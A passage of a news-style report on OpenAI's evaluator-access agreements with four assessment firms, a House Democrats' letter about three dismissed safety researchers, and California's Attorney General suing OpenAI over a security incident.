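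On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the assessors will get access to some internal models, source code and monitoring systems, and can talk to the researchers responsible. This improves on short tests from outside. But Altman had promised assessors access like an employee's, and Zvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that they cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and may speak only to certain people. The three dismissed researchers all called the agreements a retreat from Altman's promise.

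Apollo's terms show how much may still depend on employees' willingness to talk. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. A frank employee can therefore still tell the assessors where to look, even if they cannot publish what she says.

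### Questions from Congress and a lawsuit in California

On 29 October, 20 House Democrats wrote to Altman about the dismissals. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that they asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissing them. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns, and wanted Altman to promise not to dismiss people who share safety information. They sent 11 sets of questions and asked for answers by 13 November. As members of the minority party, they could not compel him to reply.

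As of early December, there was no known public reply, lawsuit by the three researchers, or independent finding on why OpenAI dismissed them.

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he alleges that the company tested dangerous models without adequate security or monitoring, and blames a culture that put growth and speed before safety. OpenAI replied that he was singling it out for a problem that every major AI developer had found. Bonta's claims are for public nuisance and unfair competition, so the court could decide the case without ruling on the dismissals. But if the case goes ahead, his lawyers can seek internal records and question executives under oath about the warnings they received before July.
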